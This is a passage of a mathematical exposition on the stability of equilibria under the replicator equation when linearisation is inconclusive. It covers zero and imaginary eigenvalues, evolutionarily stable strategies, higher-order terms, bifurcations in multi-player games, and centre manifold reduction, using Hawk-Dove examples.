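# Stability in evolutionary games when linearisation fails: zero eigenvalues, centre manifolds and higher-order terms

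## Why eigenvalues can leave stability undecided

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members follow strategies and earn payoffs that depend on what the others do. Strategies that earn more become more common over time. Much of the subject concerns whether a population returns to an equilibrium, a state in which no strategy's share changes, after a small disturbance. The standard method approximates the equations of motion near the equilibrium with linear ones and uses their eigenvalues, whose real parts give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. This method fails when some eigenvalues are zero or purely imaginary and none has a positive real part. Stability then depends on the higher-order terms that the linear approximation omits.

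### Shares, payoffs and the replicator equation

In a large population with n strategies, let xᵢ denote the share of individuals who use strategy i. Shares cannot be negative and add up to one, so the possible population states x = (x₁, …, xₙ) form a simplex, which is a line segment for two strategies, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. At a corner everyone uses the same strategy. On a boundary edge or face at least one strategy is missing.

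In a matrix game, individuals meet in random pairs, and a user of strategy i earns a fixed payoff aᵢⱼ against a user of strategy j. These payoffs form the payoff matrix A. The expected payoff of strategy i is then (Ax)ᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ, and the population's average payoff is x·Ax = x₁(Ax)₁ + … + xₙ(Ax)ₙ.

The dynamics come from Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They supposed that the number of individuals using a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff. The strategy's share then grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average:

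xᵢ' = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax],

where the prime stands for the rate of change in time. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named this the replicator equation in 1983.

The Hawk-Dove game is a small example. Two animals compete for a resource worth 2. Two Doves share it, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight, which reduces the loser's payoff by 4.

| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove |
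|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If Hawks make up a fifth of the population, a Hawk earns 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 on average and a Dove earns 0.8. The population average is 0.92, so the Hawk share rises at the rate 0.2 × (1.4 − 0.92) = 0.096. With x for the Hawk share, the whole equation reduces to

x' = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x),

which has equilibria at x = 0, x = 1/2 and x = 1. At the middle one Hawks and Doves both earn 1/2. That is the general pattern: at an equilibrium all strategies in use earn the same.

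### Two meanings of "stable"

An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if states that start close enough to it stay close to it. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all states that start close enough converge to it. Usage varies, and in Taylor and Jonker's paper "stable" means only that nearby trajectories converge to the equilibrium.

Convergence to a rest point is not enough to make it stable. Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*, gives the example of a flow that runs clockwise round a circle with a single rest point. Every state converges to the rest point, but it is not Lyapunov stable, because a state just past it must travel all the way round the circle before returning.

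In a game, "close" means close within the simplex. A population at a corner can only move inwards because shares cannot be negative, so the formula's behaviour outside the simplex does not affect stability.

### The linear test and the gap in it

Let p be an equilibrium and u = x − p a small deviation from it. Expanding the dynamics in powers of u gives u' = Ju plus terms of second and higher order. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of the dynamics at p. Along an eigenvector with a real eigenvalue λ, the linear part makes deviations grow or shrink like e^(λt). A complex pair σ ± iω produces rotation, with growth or decay at rate σ. The linear test has two halves:

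- If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
- If at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable, whatever the others are.

In the Hawk-Dove game, the derivative of x(1 − x)(1 − 2x) at x = 1/2 is −1/2, so the mixed population is asymptotically stable. At x = 0 and x = 1 the derivative is 1, so both corners are unstable.

The two halves don't cover the case where no real part is positive but at least one is zero. An equilibrium is called degenerate if any of its eigenvalues has zero real part, and hyperbolic otherwise. The proofs in Hanche-Olsen (2007), *Linearization at equilibrium points*, help locate the problem. When all real parts are negative, a change of coordinates makes half the squared distance to the equilibrium, |u|²/2, change at a rate of at most −ε|u|² plus a remainder, for some positive ε. The remainder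 comes from the terms that linearisation discards, and is small compared with |u|² near the equilibrium. With ε = 0.1, a deviation of 0.01 and a remainder of about |u|³, the term −ε|u|² is −0.00001 and the remainder is about a tenth of that size. The remainder becomes relatively smaller closer to the equilibrium. But if a real part is zero, ε is zero along the corresponding direction, so only the remainder is left there, however small the deviation.

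Three equations in one variable have the same linearisation at the origin, x' = 0, and so the same eigenvalue, zero.

| Equation | Solution from x₀ | Starting at x₀ = 0.1 | The origin is |
|---|---|---|---|
| x' = −x³ | x₀/√(1 + 2x₀²t) | halves by t = 150 | asymptotically stable |
| x' = x³ | x₀/√(1 − 2x₀²t) | doubles by t = 37.5 | unstable |
| x' = x² | x₀/(1 − x₀t) | doubles by t = 5 | unstable |

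Teschl (2012), in *Ordinary Differential Equations and Dynamical Systems*, uses the cubic pair to make this point. In the quadratic case, a start at −0.1 converges to zero, but the origin is unstable because positive starts move away from it. If the state space contained only zero and negative values, the same equation would make the origin asymptotically stable. The corners of a simplex are one-sided in this way.

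Convergence without a negative eigenvalue is also slow. Under x' = −x³, x takes 150 units of time to fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and another 600 to halve again, whereas under x' = −x every halving takes about 0.69 units.

When one eigenvalue is zero, linearisation can leave stability undecided even if all the others are negative. LibreTexts' *Ordinary Differential Equations* includes the system x' = −x, y' = y²(1 − y²), whose eigenvalues at the origin are −1 and 0. From (0.1, 0.1), x falls below 0.001 by t = 5, while y roughly doubles on its way to 1. The origin is therefore unstable, even though x decays quickly. In this system the equations for x and y are independent. When the fast and slow directions interact, the slow motion takes place on a curve or surface called the centre manifold, which will be needed to analyse the Hawk-Dove game with a third strategy.

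A pair of purely imaginary eigenvalues also leaves stability undecided. For the system x' = −y + ax(x² + y²), y' = x + ay(x² + y²), the eigenvalues at the origin are ±i for every a. The distance r from the origin obeys r' = ar³, so orbits spiral in if a is negative, spiral out if a is positive, and are circles if a is zero.

A nearly zero eigenvalue also calls for some caution. For x' = −0.001x + x², the eigenvalue test correctly classifies x = 0 as asymptotically stable, but on the positive side only solutions that start below 0.001 converge to it, and those that start above 0.001 move away.

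### What linearisation does guarantee

Around 1960, Philip Hartman and David Grobman independently proved a result for hyperbolic equilibria that is much stronger than the linear test. Near such an equilibrium, a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse carries the orbits of the linearised system onto those of the full system, with the same timing. This change of coordinates preserves stability but may not preserve finer detail. Hanche-Olsen shows that it can turn orbits that run straight into the equilibrium into orbits that spiral into it.

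The condition on the eigenvalues cannot be dropped. The equation x' = −x³ has a single rest point, at the origin, but in its linearisation there, x' = 0, every point is a rest point. A change of coordinates maps rest points to rest points, so none can turn one system into the other.

In a recent extension, *Global linearization without hyperbolicity*, Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) proved that near any asymptotically stable equilibrium, hyperbolic or not, suitable continuous coordinates turn the dynamics into y' = −y. For example, if x' = −x³ and x is positive, the coordinate y = exp(−1/(2x²)) satisfies y' = −y because its exponent falls at rate 1. But the theorem assumes asymptotic stability, which must first be established by other means.

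### What is special to games

The replicator equation has two features that affect how one reads its eigenvalues. The first produces a number to ignore.

Because the shares add up to one, an n-strategy population can move in only n − 1 independent directions, but a Jacobian computed in all n coordinates has n eigenvalues. The extra eigenvalue describes what would happen if the shares had a total S slightly different from one. Adding up the replicator equations gives S' = (x·Ax)(1 − S), so near S = 1 an error in the total decays at a rate equal to the average payoff. The extra eigenvalue is therefore minus the average payoff at the equilibrium. Sigmund (1984), in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, notes that this eigenvalue is irrelevant because its eigenvector is the equilibrium p itself, which leads out of the simplex.

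Counting eigenvalues for deviations that leave the simplex can misclassify an equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) note in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that adding a constant to all entries in a column of the payoff matrix A leaves the replicator equation on the simplex unchanged. At the mixed Hawk-Dove equilibrium the average payoff is 1/2, and the two-coordinate Jacobian has eigenvalues −1/2 and −1/2. Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff changes them to −1/2 and 0, which makes the equilibrium look degenerate. Subtracting 1 instead gives −1/2 and +1/2, which makes it look unstable. The population behaves identically in all three versions. Eliminating one share before differentiating avoids the error, as does keeping only the eigenvalues for deviations that sum to zero.

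The second feature is that absent strategies stay absent. If xᵢ = 0 then xᵢ' = 0, so every face of the simplex is invariant. At an equilibrium p on a face, the eigenvalues therefore fall into two groups. If k strategies are in use, k − 1 eigenvalues describe disturbances among them. The other n − k are transversal eigenvalues, one for each absent strategy. The transversal eigenvalue of strategy i is (Ap)ᵢ − p·Ap, its payoff as a rare newcomer minus the average payoff, so finding it requires no matrix algebra. In an all-Dove population, a rare Hawk earns 2 and the average is 1, so the eigenvalue is 1, which matches the result of the linear test at that corner.

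A positive transversal eigenvalue means that a rare strategy can invade. If none is positive, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, a state against which no strategy earns more than those already in use. Hofbauer and Sigmund list as a standard result that every Lyapunov stable equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium need not be stable. If a transversal eigenvalue is zero, the rare strategy earns exactly as much as the residents, and whether it spreads depends on how payoffs change once it is no longer rare.

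### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Game theorists have a stability concept that involves no dynamics. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973. A strategy p, possibly a mixture, is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if two conditions hold for every alternative q:

- q·Ap ≤ p·Ap: against p, the alternative earns no more than p does.
- If these two payoffs are equal, then q·Aq < p·Aq: against q, the alternative earns less than p does.

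The half-and-half mixture in the Hawk-Dove game satisfies both conditions. Every alternative ties with it in the first condition. Against an alternative that plays Hawk with probability h, the mixture earns (3 − 4h)/2, while the alternative earns 1 − 2h² against itself. The difference is 2(h − 1/2)², which is positive unless h = 1/2.

*A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026) gives a matrix test for whether an equilibrium at which all strategies are in use is an ESS. The test uses a symmetric matrix B, built from the payoffs, with entries bᵢⱼ = −(aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ − aₙᵢ − aᵢₙ − aₙⱼ − aⱼₙ + 2aₙₙ), where i and j run from 1 to n − 1. If the equilibrium is the only one in the interior, it is an ESS exactly when B is positive definite, meaning that u·Bu is positive for every non-zero u. If u·Bu is never negative but is zero for some non-zero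 u, the equilibrium is still Lyapunov stable. In the Hawk-Dove game, B is the single number 4, so the equilibrium is an ESS.

A regular ESS is an ESS at which every unused strategy earns strictly less than those in use, so no transversal eigenvalue is zero. Taylor and Jonker proved that a regular ESS always passes the linear test. *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) proved that a regular ESS is also asymptotically stable under several families of dynamics other than the replicator equation. An ESS that is not regular is still asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, but this cannot be proved from the eigenvalues.

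Taylor and Jonker thought that one could always assume regularity. They argued that payoffs in a model are only approximations, and that an arbitrarily small change in them makes every ESS regular. This argument is fair when payoffs are independent measurements, but much weaker when a tie comes from the rules of the game. For example, two strategies for a repeated game that both cooperate until the other player defects earn the same against each other, and changing the payoff numbers does not separate them.

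An equilibrium can pass the linear test without being an ESS. Taylor and Jonker's example has payoff rows (2, 1, 5), (5, α, 0) and (1, 4, 3), where α can vary. For this game, Chen and colleagues' matrix B has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2 − 2α) and determinant −4α, so the interior equilibrium is an ESS only for negative α. But by the linear test it is asymptotically stable for every α below 3.

At α = 3 the eigenvalues do not determine whether the equilibrium, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is stable. All rows and columns of A sum to 8, and the Jacobian is A/3 for deviations that sum to zero. One eigenvalue of A is 8, its trace is 8 and its determinant is 88, so the other two eigenvalues have sum 0 and product 11. Dividing them by 3 gives ±i√11/3, about ±1.11i, whose real parts are zero. Taylor and Jonker wrote that higher-order terms make the equilibrium stable, in the sense that nearby orbits converge to it.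 They inferred that for α slightly above 3 a stable limit cycle, an isolated closed orbit that attracts nearby orbits, must surround it. Both claims are wrong. Josef Hofbauer proved in 1981 that three-strategy replicator equations have no isolated periodic orbits. Subtracting 2, 3 and 3 from the columns of A turns the α = 3 game into a version of rock-paper-scissors with determinant zero. By a theorem of Christopher Zeeman's that Hofbauer and Sigmund report, all interior orbits around the equilibrium of such a game are closed, so they do not converge to it.

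### Lyapunov functions and LaSalle's principle

A Lyapunov function can establish stability without eigenvalues. It has a strict minimum at the equilibrium and never increases along nearby orbits. (A function with a strict maximum that never decreases works equally well.) If such a function exists, the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, because an orbit that starts close enough to the minimum cannot reach the higher values around it. If the function strictly decreases everywhere nearby except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

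In the Hawk-Dove game, the product x(1 − x) has its maximum at x = 1/2. It changes at the rate x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)², which is positive at every other state where both strategies are present. For every ESS, a similar product of shares has its maximum at the ESS and increases at all other nearby states.

Often the best available Lyapunov function has zero rate of change along orbits at some states other than the equilibrium. LaSalle's invariance principle covers this case. In Teschl's version, the equilibrium is still asymptotically stable if no other nearby orbit stays forever among the states where this rate is zero.

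The system x' = y, y' = −x³ − y, which describes a particle in a flat-bottomed valley with friction, has eigenvalues −1 and 0 at the origin, so the linear test is inconclusive. The energy V = y²/2 + x⁴/4 has a strict minimum at the origin and changes at the rate −y², so it decreases except when y = 0. If y = 0 but x ≠ 0, then y' = −x³ is nonzero, so the particle starts to move and loses energy again. The origin is therefore asymptotically stable. Replacing −x³ with +x³ leaves the Jacobian at the origin unchanged but makes the origin unstable.

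## Two-strategy games: the first non-zero term decides

In a population with two strategies, A and B, the state is a single number, the share x of A. It can only rise, fall or stay put, which makes stability a question about signs. Let g(x) be the expected payoff of A minus that of B. The replicator equation becomes

x' = x(1 − x)g(x),

so A spreads where g is positive and declines where g is negative.

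### The order and the sign

Let p be an equilibrium, let u = x − p, and let cuᵏ be the first non-zero term when the right-hand side is expanded in powers of u. Close enough to p, this term outweighs all the later ones, so u' has the same sign as cuᵏ. In u' = −u³ + 5u⁴, for example, the fourth-order term is half the size of the cubic term at u = 0.1, but only a twentieth of its size at u = 0.01.

If that sign means motion towards p on one side, a population that starts on that side and close to p converges to p. It can't pass p, because solutions never cross a rest point, and it can't converge to a point before p, because there is no other rest point nearby.

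| First non-zero term | Equilibrium inside the interval | Equilibrium at x = 0, where u ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| odd order, c < 0 | asymptotically stable | asymptotically stable |
| odd order, c > 0 | unstable | unstable |
| even order, c < 0 | attracts from above only, so unstable | asymptotically stable |
| even order, c > 0 | attracts from below only, so unstable | unstable |

The last column also applies at x = 1 if u stands for the share of B. The linear test is the case k = 1. If g is zero everywhere, there is no first non-zero term and every mixture is an equilibrium, as on the lines of equilibria in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

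The order of the first non-zero term also determines how fast the distance u to the equilibrium shrinks. For c > 0, u eventually follows a power law, falling like 1/(ct) under u' = −cu² and like 1/√(2ct) under u' = −cu³.

### A corner with eigenvalue zero

The Hawk-Dove game acquires a degenerate corner if injuries become cheaper. Keep the resource at 2, but let the loser of a fight lose 2 instead of 4. Two Hawks then average 0 each. Subtracting 1 from both payoffs against Dove, which leaves the dynamics unchanged, gives this game:

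| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 1 |
| Dove | 0 | 0 |

It is the critical case of an example that Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, used to show how equilibria trade stability. A rare Dove among Hawks earns exactly what the Hawks earn, so its transversal eigenvalue is zero. With y for the Dove share, Hawks earn y on average and Doves earn 0, so

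y' = −y²(1 − y).

The first non-zero term is −y². Since y cannot be negative, the all-Hawk population is asymptotically stable.

Hawk is also an ESS here, though not a regular one. Every strategy earns 0 against Hawk, so the first ESS condition holds only with equality. Against an alternative that plays Dove with probability h, Hawk earns h, while the alternative earns h(1 − h) against itself. The difference, h², is positive for every h above zero. A theorem covered later shows that every ESS is asymptotically stable, but in one dimension the quadratic term is enough to prove stability.

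The return to the corner is slow. Integrating the equation shows that the time the Dove share y takes to fall from one value to another is the difference in 1/y + ln((1 − y)/y) between the two values. This expression is 12.2 at y = 0.1 and 104.6 at y = 0.01, so the fall takes about 92 time units, compared with 2.3 for exponential decay at rate 1. The next tenfold fall, to 0.001, takes about 902 units, whereas exponential decay would again take 2.3.

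### A small change in payoffs

Now let an injury cost 2 + 2ε, where ε is a small number of either sign. Adjusting the columns as before gives Zeeman's general payoff rows, (0, 1) for Hawk and (ε, 0) for Dove, and the equation

y' = y(1 − y)[ε − (1 + ε)y].

Besides the two corners, this has an equilibrium at y = ε/(1 + ε), with eigenvalue −ε/(1 + ε). For small ε it lies close to the all-Hawk corner, whose eigenvalue is ε.

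| ε | Eigenvalue at the all-Hawk corner | Other equilibrium | Its eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | y = 0.0099 | −0.0099 |
| 0 | 0 | at the corner itself | 0 |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | y = −0.0101, outside the interval | 0.0101 |

When the loss from injury is slightly more than 2, the stable mixture contains a few Doves. As the loss falls to 2, this mixture moves to the all-Hawk corner, and below 2 the corner is stable with a negative eigenvalue. Zeeman called this an exchange of stabilities, but later authors usually call it a transcritical bifurcation. At ε = 1, where the loss is 4, the formula gives the original mixture of half Hawks and half Doves.

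Zeeman pointed out that the form of the replicator equation restricts what can happen here. A change in payoffs leaves the corner an equilibrium, because absent strategies stay absent, whereas an arbitrary change to the equation could add a constant term, as mutation does. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (Balabanova, Duong and Han, 2025) includes a kind of mutation in which individuals change strategy at a rate μ, whatever the payoffs. This would add μ(1 − 2y) to the equation for the Dove share y. At ε = 0, a rate of μ = 0.0001 holds Doves at about 1% of the population, because selection against them is only quadratic in y. If an injury reduced a player's payoff by 1, rare Doves would decline at rate 0.5, and the same mutation rate would sustain only 0.02%. A degenerate corner may therefore be stable but poorly predict the make-up of a population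 with occasional mutants.

### Larger groups and repeated roots

In a two-strategy matrix game, the graph of g is a straight line. An interior equilibrium therefore has a non-zero eigenvalue unless g is zero everywhere. More complicated behaviour inside the interval requires nonlinear payoffs. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004) note in *The Dynamics of Public Goods* that interactions in groups of more than two can make payoffs nonlinear.

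Suppose each individual plays with n others drawn at random, and let dₖ be the gain from playing A instead of B when k of those others play A. Averaging over the possible groups gives

g(x) = Σ C(n, k) xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dₖ,

where k runs from 0 to n and C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing k of the n co-players. In Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, the list d₀, d₁, …, dₙ settles the stability of both corners without any calculus. The all-B population is stable exactly when the first non-zero entry is negative, and the all-A population exactly when the last non-zero entry is positive.

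One of their applications is a public good that appears only if at least m group members cooperate, and cooperators bear the cost only if it appears. With groups of five, a threshold of three, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the gains from cooperating are 0, 0, 1, −1 and −1 when 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 other members cooperate. Because the first two gains are zero, the eigenvalue at full defection and the quadratic term are both zero. The first non-zero term is 6x³, which is positive, so cooperators invade, but they need about 657 time units to grow from 1% to 2% of the population. They eventually settle at about 54%, though an observer who watched for only 100 time units could easily take full defection to be stable.

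Peña and colleagues show that an equilibrium inside the interval is stable exactly when g changes from positive to negative there. This sign change requires a root of odd multiplicity.

A three-player game illustrates the double root. Let A's advantage be +1, −1 and +1 when 0, 1 and 2 co-players use A. Then g(x) = (1 − x)² − 2x(1 − x) + x² = (1 − 2x)², and

x' = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)².

At x = 1/2 the eigenvalue is zero, and the equation becomes u' = u² − 4u⁴, where u = x − 1/2. A population that starts at 0.4 moves towards 1/2 and reaches 0.49 after about 90 time units. One that starts at 0.51 moves away, reaching 0.6 after about 90 time units and 0.99 about 12 units later. So the equilibrium is unstable, although half of all starting points lead to it.

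This game belongs to a borderline category in the classification of three-player games by Bukowski and Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*. They describe the mixed equilibrium of that category as stable from the right and unstable from the left. That is correct for the mirror-image game, with advantages −1, +1 and −1, but the equilibrium here is stable from the left and unstable from the right.

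A fourth player changes the outcome. If A's advantage is +1, −1, +1 and −1 against 0, 1, 2 and 3 co-players using A, then

x' = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)³,

and near x = 1/2 the equation is u' = −2u³ + 8u⁵. The order is odd and the coefficient negative, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The distance falls like 1/(2√t), and shrinking it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 2,480 time units.

Bukowski and Miękisz proved that in symmetric games with two strategies, for any number of players, a state is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable. In a larger group, an ESS must outperform any sufficiently rare mutant. The 50:50 mixture is therefore an ESS in the four-player game but not in the three-player one. With two or three players, an interior ESS always has g' < 0, so linearisation shows that it is stable. With four players, an interior ESS can have g' = 0, as the 50:50 mixture does.

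The two repeated roots also respond differently to small payoff changes:

- **Three players.** Charging A-players an extra 0.01 splits the double root into a stable equilibrium at 0.45 and an unstable one at 0.55. Paying them an extra 0.01 removes both. The population then passes from 0.4 to 0.6 in about 45 time units, and A takes over.
- **Four players.** No small change can remove the equilibrium, because g still has to get from positive to negative. But the equilibrium can move a long way. A bonus of 0.001 for A shifts it from 0.5 to 0.55, whereas in the original Hawk-Dove game the same bonus for Hawks shifts the mixture by 0.0005.

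The triple root can also split into three. Adding 0.02(x − 1/2) to g changes each entry in the list of gains by at most 0.01, but it produces stable equilibria at 0.45 and 0.55 with an unstable one between them. Bukowski and Miękisz give a four-player game of this type with stable mixtures at 1/4 and 3/4.

### Why interior equilibria of matrix games do not merge

When two equilibria meet and vanish, as in the three-player game, the event is called a saddle-node or fold bifurcation. Zeeman proved that this cannot happen in a matrix game, however many strategies it has. At an interior equilibrium, all strategies earn equal payoffs. Payoffs in a matrix game are linear in the shares, so if two interior states are equilibria, every interior state on the line through them is too. An isolated interior equilibrium is therefore the only interior equilibrium, so it cannot merge with another.

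Zeeman also proved that an isolated interior equilibrium survives every sufficiently small change in the payoffs. With two strategies, this is because the equilibrium shares of strategies 1 and 2 are in the ratio (a₂₂ − a₁₂) : (a₁₁ − a₂₁). In the original Hawk-Dove game this ratio is −1 : −1, so each strategy has half the population. A small change in the payoffs changes both numbers slightly, so the equilibrium moves slightly and cannot disappear. In the game with injury cost 2 + 2ε the ratio is −1 : −ε. When ε falls below zero, the two numbers have opposite signs, so no pair of positive shares can have that ratio, and the equilibrium leaves the interval through the corner. For more strategies, Zeeman obtained the shares from the cofactors of the payoff matrix in the same way. He contrasted this persistence with the equation y' = y², whose isolated rest point disappears when any positive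 constant is added to the right-hand side.

Suppose an interior equilibrium p of a matrix game has eigenvalue zero for some deviation v within the simplex. Moving along v then keeps all payoffs equal to first order, and therefore exactly, because payoffs are linear. Every interior state p + sv is thus an equilibrium, so p is not isolated. An isolated equilibrium of a matrix game can therefore have a zero eigenvalue only on the boundary. In the interior, it can be degenerate only through purely imaginary eigenvalues, which require at least three strategies.

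### Models in which they do merge

A small threshold game is nonlinear enough for two equilibria to merge. In groups of three, everyone receives a public good worth 1 if at least two members cooperate, and each cooperator pays a cost c regardless. The gains from cooperating are −c, 1 − c and −c when none, one or both of the others cooperate, so g(x) = 2x(1 − x) − c. At c = 0.48, the equilibrium at 0.4 is unstable and the one at 0.6 is stable. They merge at 1/2 when c = 0.5, where g(x) = −(1 − 2x)²/2, and the merged equilibrium attracts only from above. At any higher cost, cooperation dies out. Peña and colleagues proved that such a critical cost exists for every threshold strictly between one cooperator and the whole group, even if the cost also depends on how many cooperate.

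*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) models groups of five facing a shared loss that becomes more likely with each defector. Protectors contribute to the public good and give up a further 0.4 in payoff to reduce the risk. Protection works only if at least two members provide it, and then cuts the probability of the loss by a fraction ω. In populations of defectors and protectors, an unstable and a stable mixture exist at ω = 0.7, with protector shares of about 0.12 and 0.45. Lowering ω brings them together, and they merge at a share of 0.2718 when ω = 0.5254. There the payoff difference between protectors and defectors and its slope are both zero, but its second derivative is not. This is again the even-order case, and the merged equilibrium attracts only from the side with more protectors.

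None of this can be detected at the all-defector corner. A lone protector cannot reach the quorum of two, so the growth rate of rare protectors stays at about −0.93 as ω varies.

Neighbouring equilibria can also merge and disappear as the mutation rate changes. This happens in the public goods games of Balabanova and colleagues, where an institution rewards cooperators and punishes defectors. For groups of d players, the equilibria are roots of a polynomial of degree d + 1, but the model never has more than four equilibria. If every root is simple, the equilibria alternate between stable and unstable, and the largest is stable.

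Kuperman (2026), in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics*, gives an example of the remaining interior case, where the first non-zero term has odd order and a positive coefficient. Each type's fitness is its game payoff plus x(1 − x)/(x + a), where x is the type's own share. A rare type has more difficulty finding mates but experiences less crowding. In a coordination game where matching an opponent's strategy earns α more than not matching it, and with a = 0.1, the 50:50 mixture has eigenvalue zero at α = 1/1.44, about 0.694. Near the mixture, u' is about 0.42u³, where u is one strategy's share minus 1/2, so the mixture is unstable. For α just below 0.694, the mixture is linearly stable but has a narrow basin of attraction, which extends from about 0.37 to 0.63 at α = 0.68 and from about 0.43 to 0.57 at α = 0.69.

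The order-and-sign rule can also prove instability in games with more strategies, because every edge of the simplex is invariant. The model of Li and colleagues also includes ordinary cooperators, who do not pay for protection. At one critical size of the loss, the eigenvalues of the all-cooperator corner are zero for defectors and −0.4 for protectors. Along the edge between cooperators and defectors, the defector share y then obeys y' ≈ 1.63y², so it grows and the corner is unstable. This edge is a centre manifold of the corner, and when all the other eigenvalues are negative, as here, the dynamics on the centre manifold determine the corner's stability. If the coefficient of y² were negative, the corner would therefore be asymptotically stable, even against defectors and protectors arriving together. The same principle applies to the Hawk-Dove game with a third strategy, but there the centre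 manifold has to be calculated.

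## Hawk-Dove with a third strategy: reducing the problem to its slow direction

Suppose a third strategy, M, joins the Hawk-Dove game with these payoffs:

| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove | against M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In a population of half Hawks and half Doves, everyone earns 1/2, and so does a rare M-player. M's transversal eigenvalue is therefore zero, so the linear test doesn't settle whether M can invade. The other eigenvalue, for disturbances of the Hawk-Dove mix, is −1/2 as before.

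In *Evolutionary games under incompetence*, Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues (2018) study the same Hawk-Dove payoffs with a different third strategy, the Retaliator, which fights Hawks and shares with Doves. A rare Retaliator earns 0 in the half-and-half population, so its eigenvalue is −1/2. The linear test is therefore enough to show that the Retaliator dies out, unlike with M.

### The equations near the mixture

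Let y be M's share of the population, and let 1/2 + z be the fraction of Hawks among the residents (everyone else). Both y and z are zero at the equilibrium.

A Hawk earns 1 less than a Dove against a Hawk, 1 more against a Dove and 2 more against M. Hawks outnumber Doves by 2z(1 − y), so their overall advantage over Doves is 2y − 2z(1 − y). The Hawk fraction changes as in a two-strategy game:

z' = (1/4 − z²)[2y − 2z(1 − y)].

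M earns 1/2 against any resident and nothing against itself. Residents earn 1 − 2(1/2 + z)² on average against each other and 1 + 2z against M. Subtracting their overall average from M's payoff gives M's advantage, and hence

y' = y(1 − y)[(1 − y)(2z + 2z²) − y(1 + 2z)].

Close to the equilibrium, the leading terms are

z' = (2y − 2z)/4 and y' = y(−y + 2z).

M invades the Hawk-Dove mixture. Holding the mix fixed at z = 0, on the grounds that it recovers quickly from disturbances, reduces the second equation to y' = −y², which wrongly suggests that M dies out and the mixture is asymptotically stable.

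### A simpler system with the same problem

The system x' = xy, y' = −y + ax² shows the error with less algebra. Its eigenvalues at the origin are 0 and −1. Setting the fast variable y to zero gives x' = 0, which would mean that x never changes.

As long as x is non-zero, the term ax² keeps y from decaying to zero and pushes it towards ax², where the two terms of y' cancel. When y = ax², x' = ax³, so the origin is unstable if a is positive and asymptotically stable if a is negative. If a = 1 and the system starts at (0.1, 0), y rises to about 0.01 within a few time units, and x doubles by about t = 40.

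Setting the fast variable to zero can also give a definite but wrong answer. *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 26* (2023), course notes from the University of British Columbia, gives the example x' = x³ − xy, y' = −y + 2x². With y = 0, the slow equation is x' = x³, so the origin looks unstable. The correct approximation, y ≈ 2x², gives x' ≈ x³ − 2x³ = −x³, so the origin is asymptotically stable.

### The existence, reduction and approximation theorems

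In the first system, the curve that begins y = ax² is a centre manifold. Carr (1982), in *Applications of Centre Manifold Theory*, gives the standard treatment of three theorems that justify working on this curve. They apply to systems of the form

x' = Ax + f(x, y), y' = By + g(x, y),

where x and y may be single numbers or vectors. All eigenvalues of A have zero real part, and all eigenvalues of B have negative real part. The functions f and g contain only nonlinear terms: they have continuous second derivatives, and at the origin both the functions and their first derivatives are zero.

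The existence theorem guarantees a function h, defined for small x, with h(0) = 0 and h'(0) = 0, whose graph y = h(x) is invariant. An orbit that starts on the graph stays on it as long as it remains close to the origin. This graph is a centre manifold.

On the manifold, the slow variable obeys the reduced equation x' = Ax + f(x, h(x)). By the reduction theorem, the origin is Lyapunov stable, asymptotically stable or unstable in the full system exactly when it is in the reduced equation. By the same theorem, if the origin is Lyapunov stable in the reduced equation, every solution that starts close enough to the origin approaches some solution on the manifold exponentially fast.

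The exact h is seldom available, but it must satisfy

h'(x)[Ax + f(x, h(x))] = Bh(x) + g(x, h(x)).

Both sides are the rate of change of y on the manifold, the left from the chain rule and the right from the equation for y'. By the approximation theorem, if a trial function φ with φ(0) = 0 and φ'(0) = 0 satisfies this equation up to an error of order |x|^q, with q > 1, then φ differs from h by at most that order. In the system x' = xy, y' = −y + ax², the trial function ax² leaves an error of 2a²x⁴. So h(x) is ax² plus terms of fourth order and above, which are too small to change the sign of x' = ax³ near the origin.

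Testing stability on the manifold works only if no eigenvalue has a positive real part. If any does, a centre manifold still exists (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Centre manifold*), but the linear test already shows that the equilibrium is unstable.

### Why the choice of centre manifold does not matter

A system can have more than one centre manifold. For x' = −x³, y' = −y, dividing the second equation by the first gives dy/dx = y/x³. Its solutions for positive x are y = C exp(−1/(2x²)), for any constant C. Each of these curves enters the origin with slope zero and, joined to the negative x-axis, forms a centre manifold.

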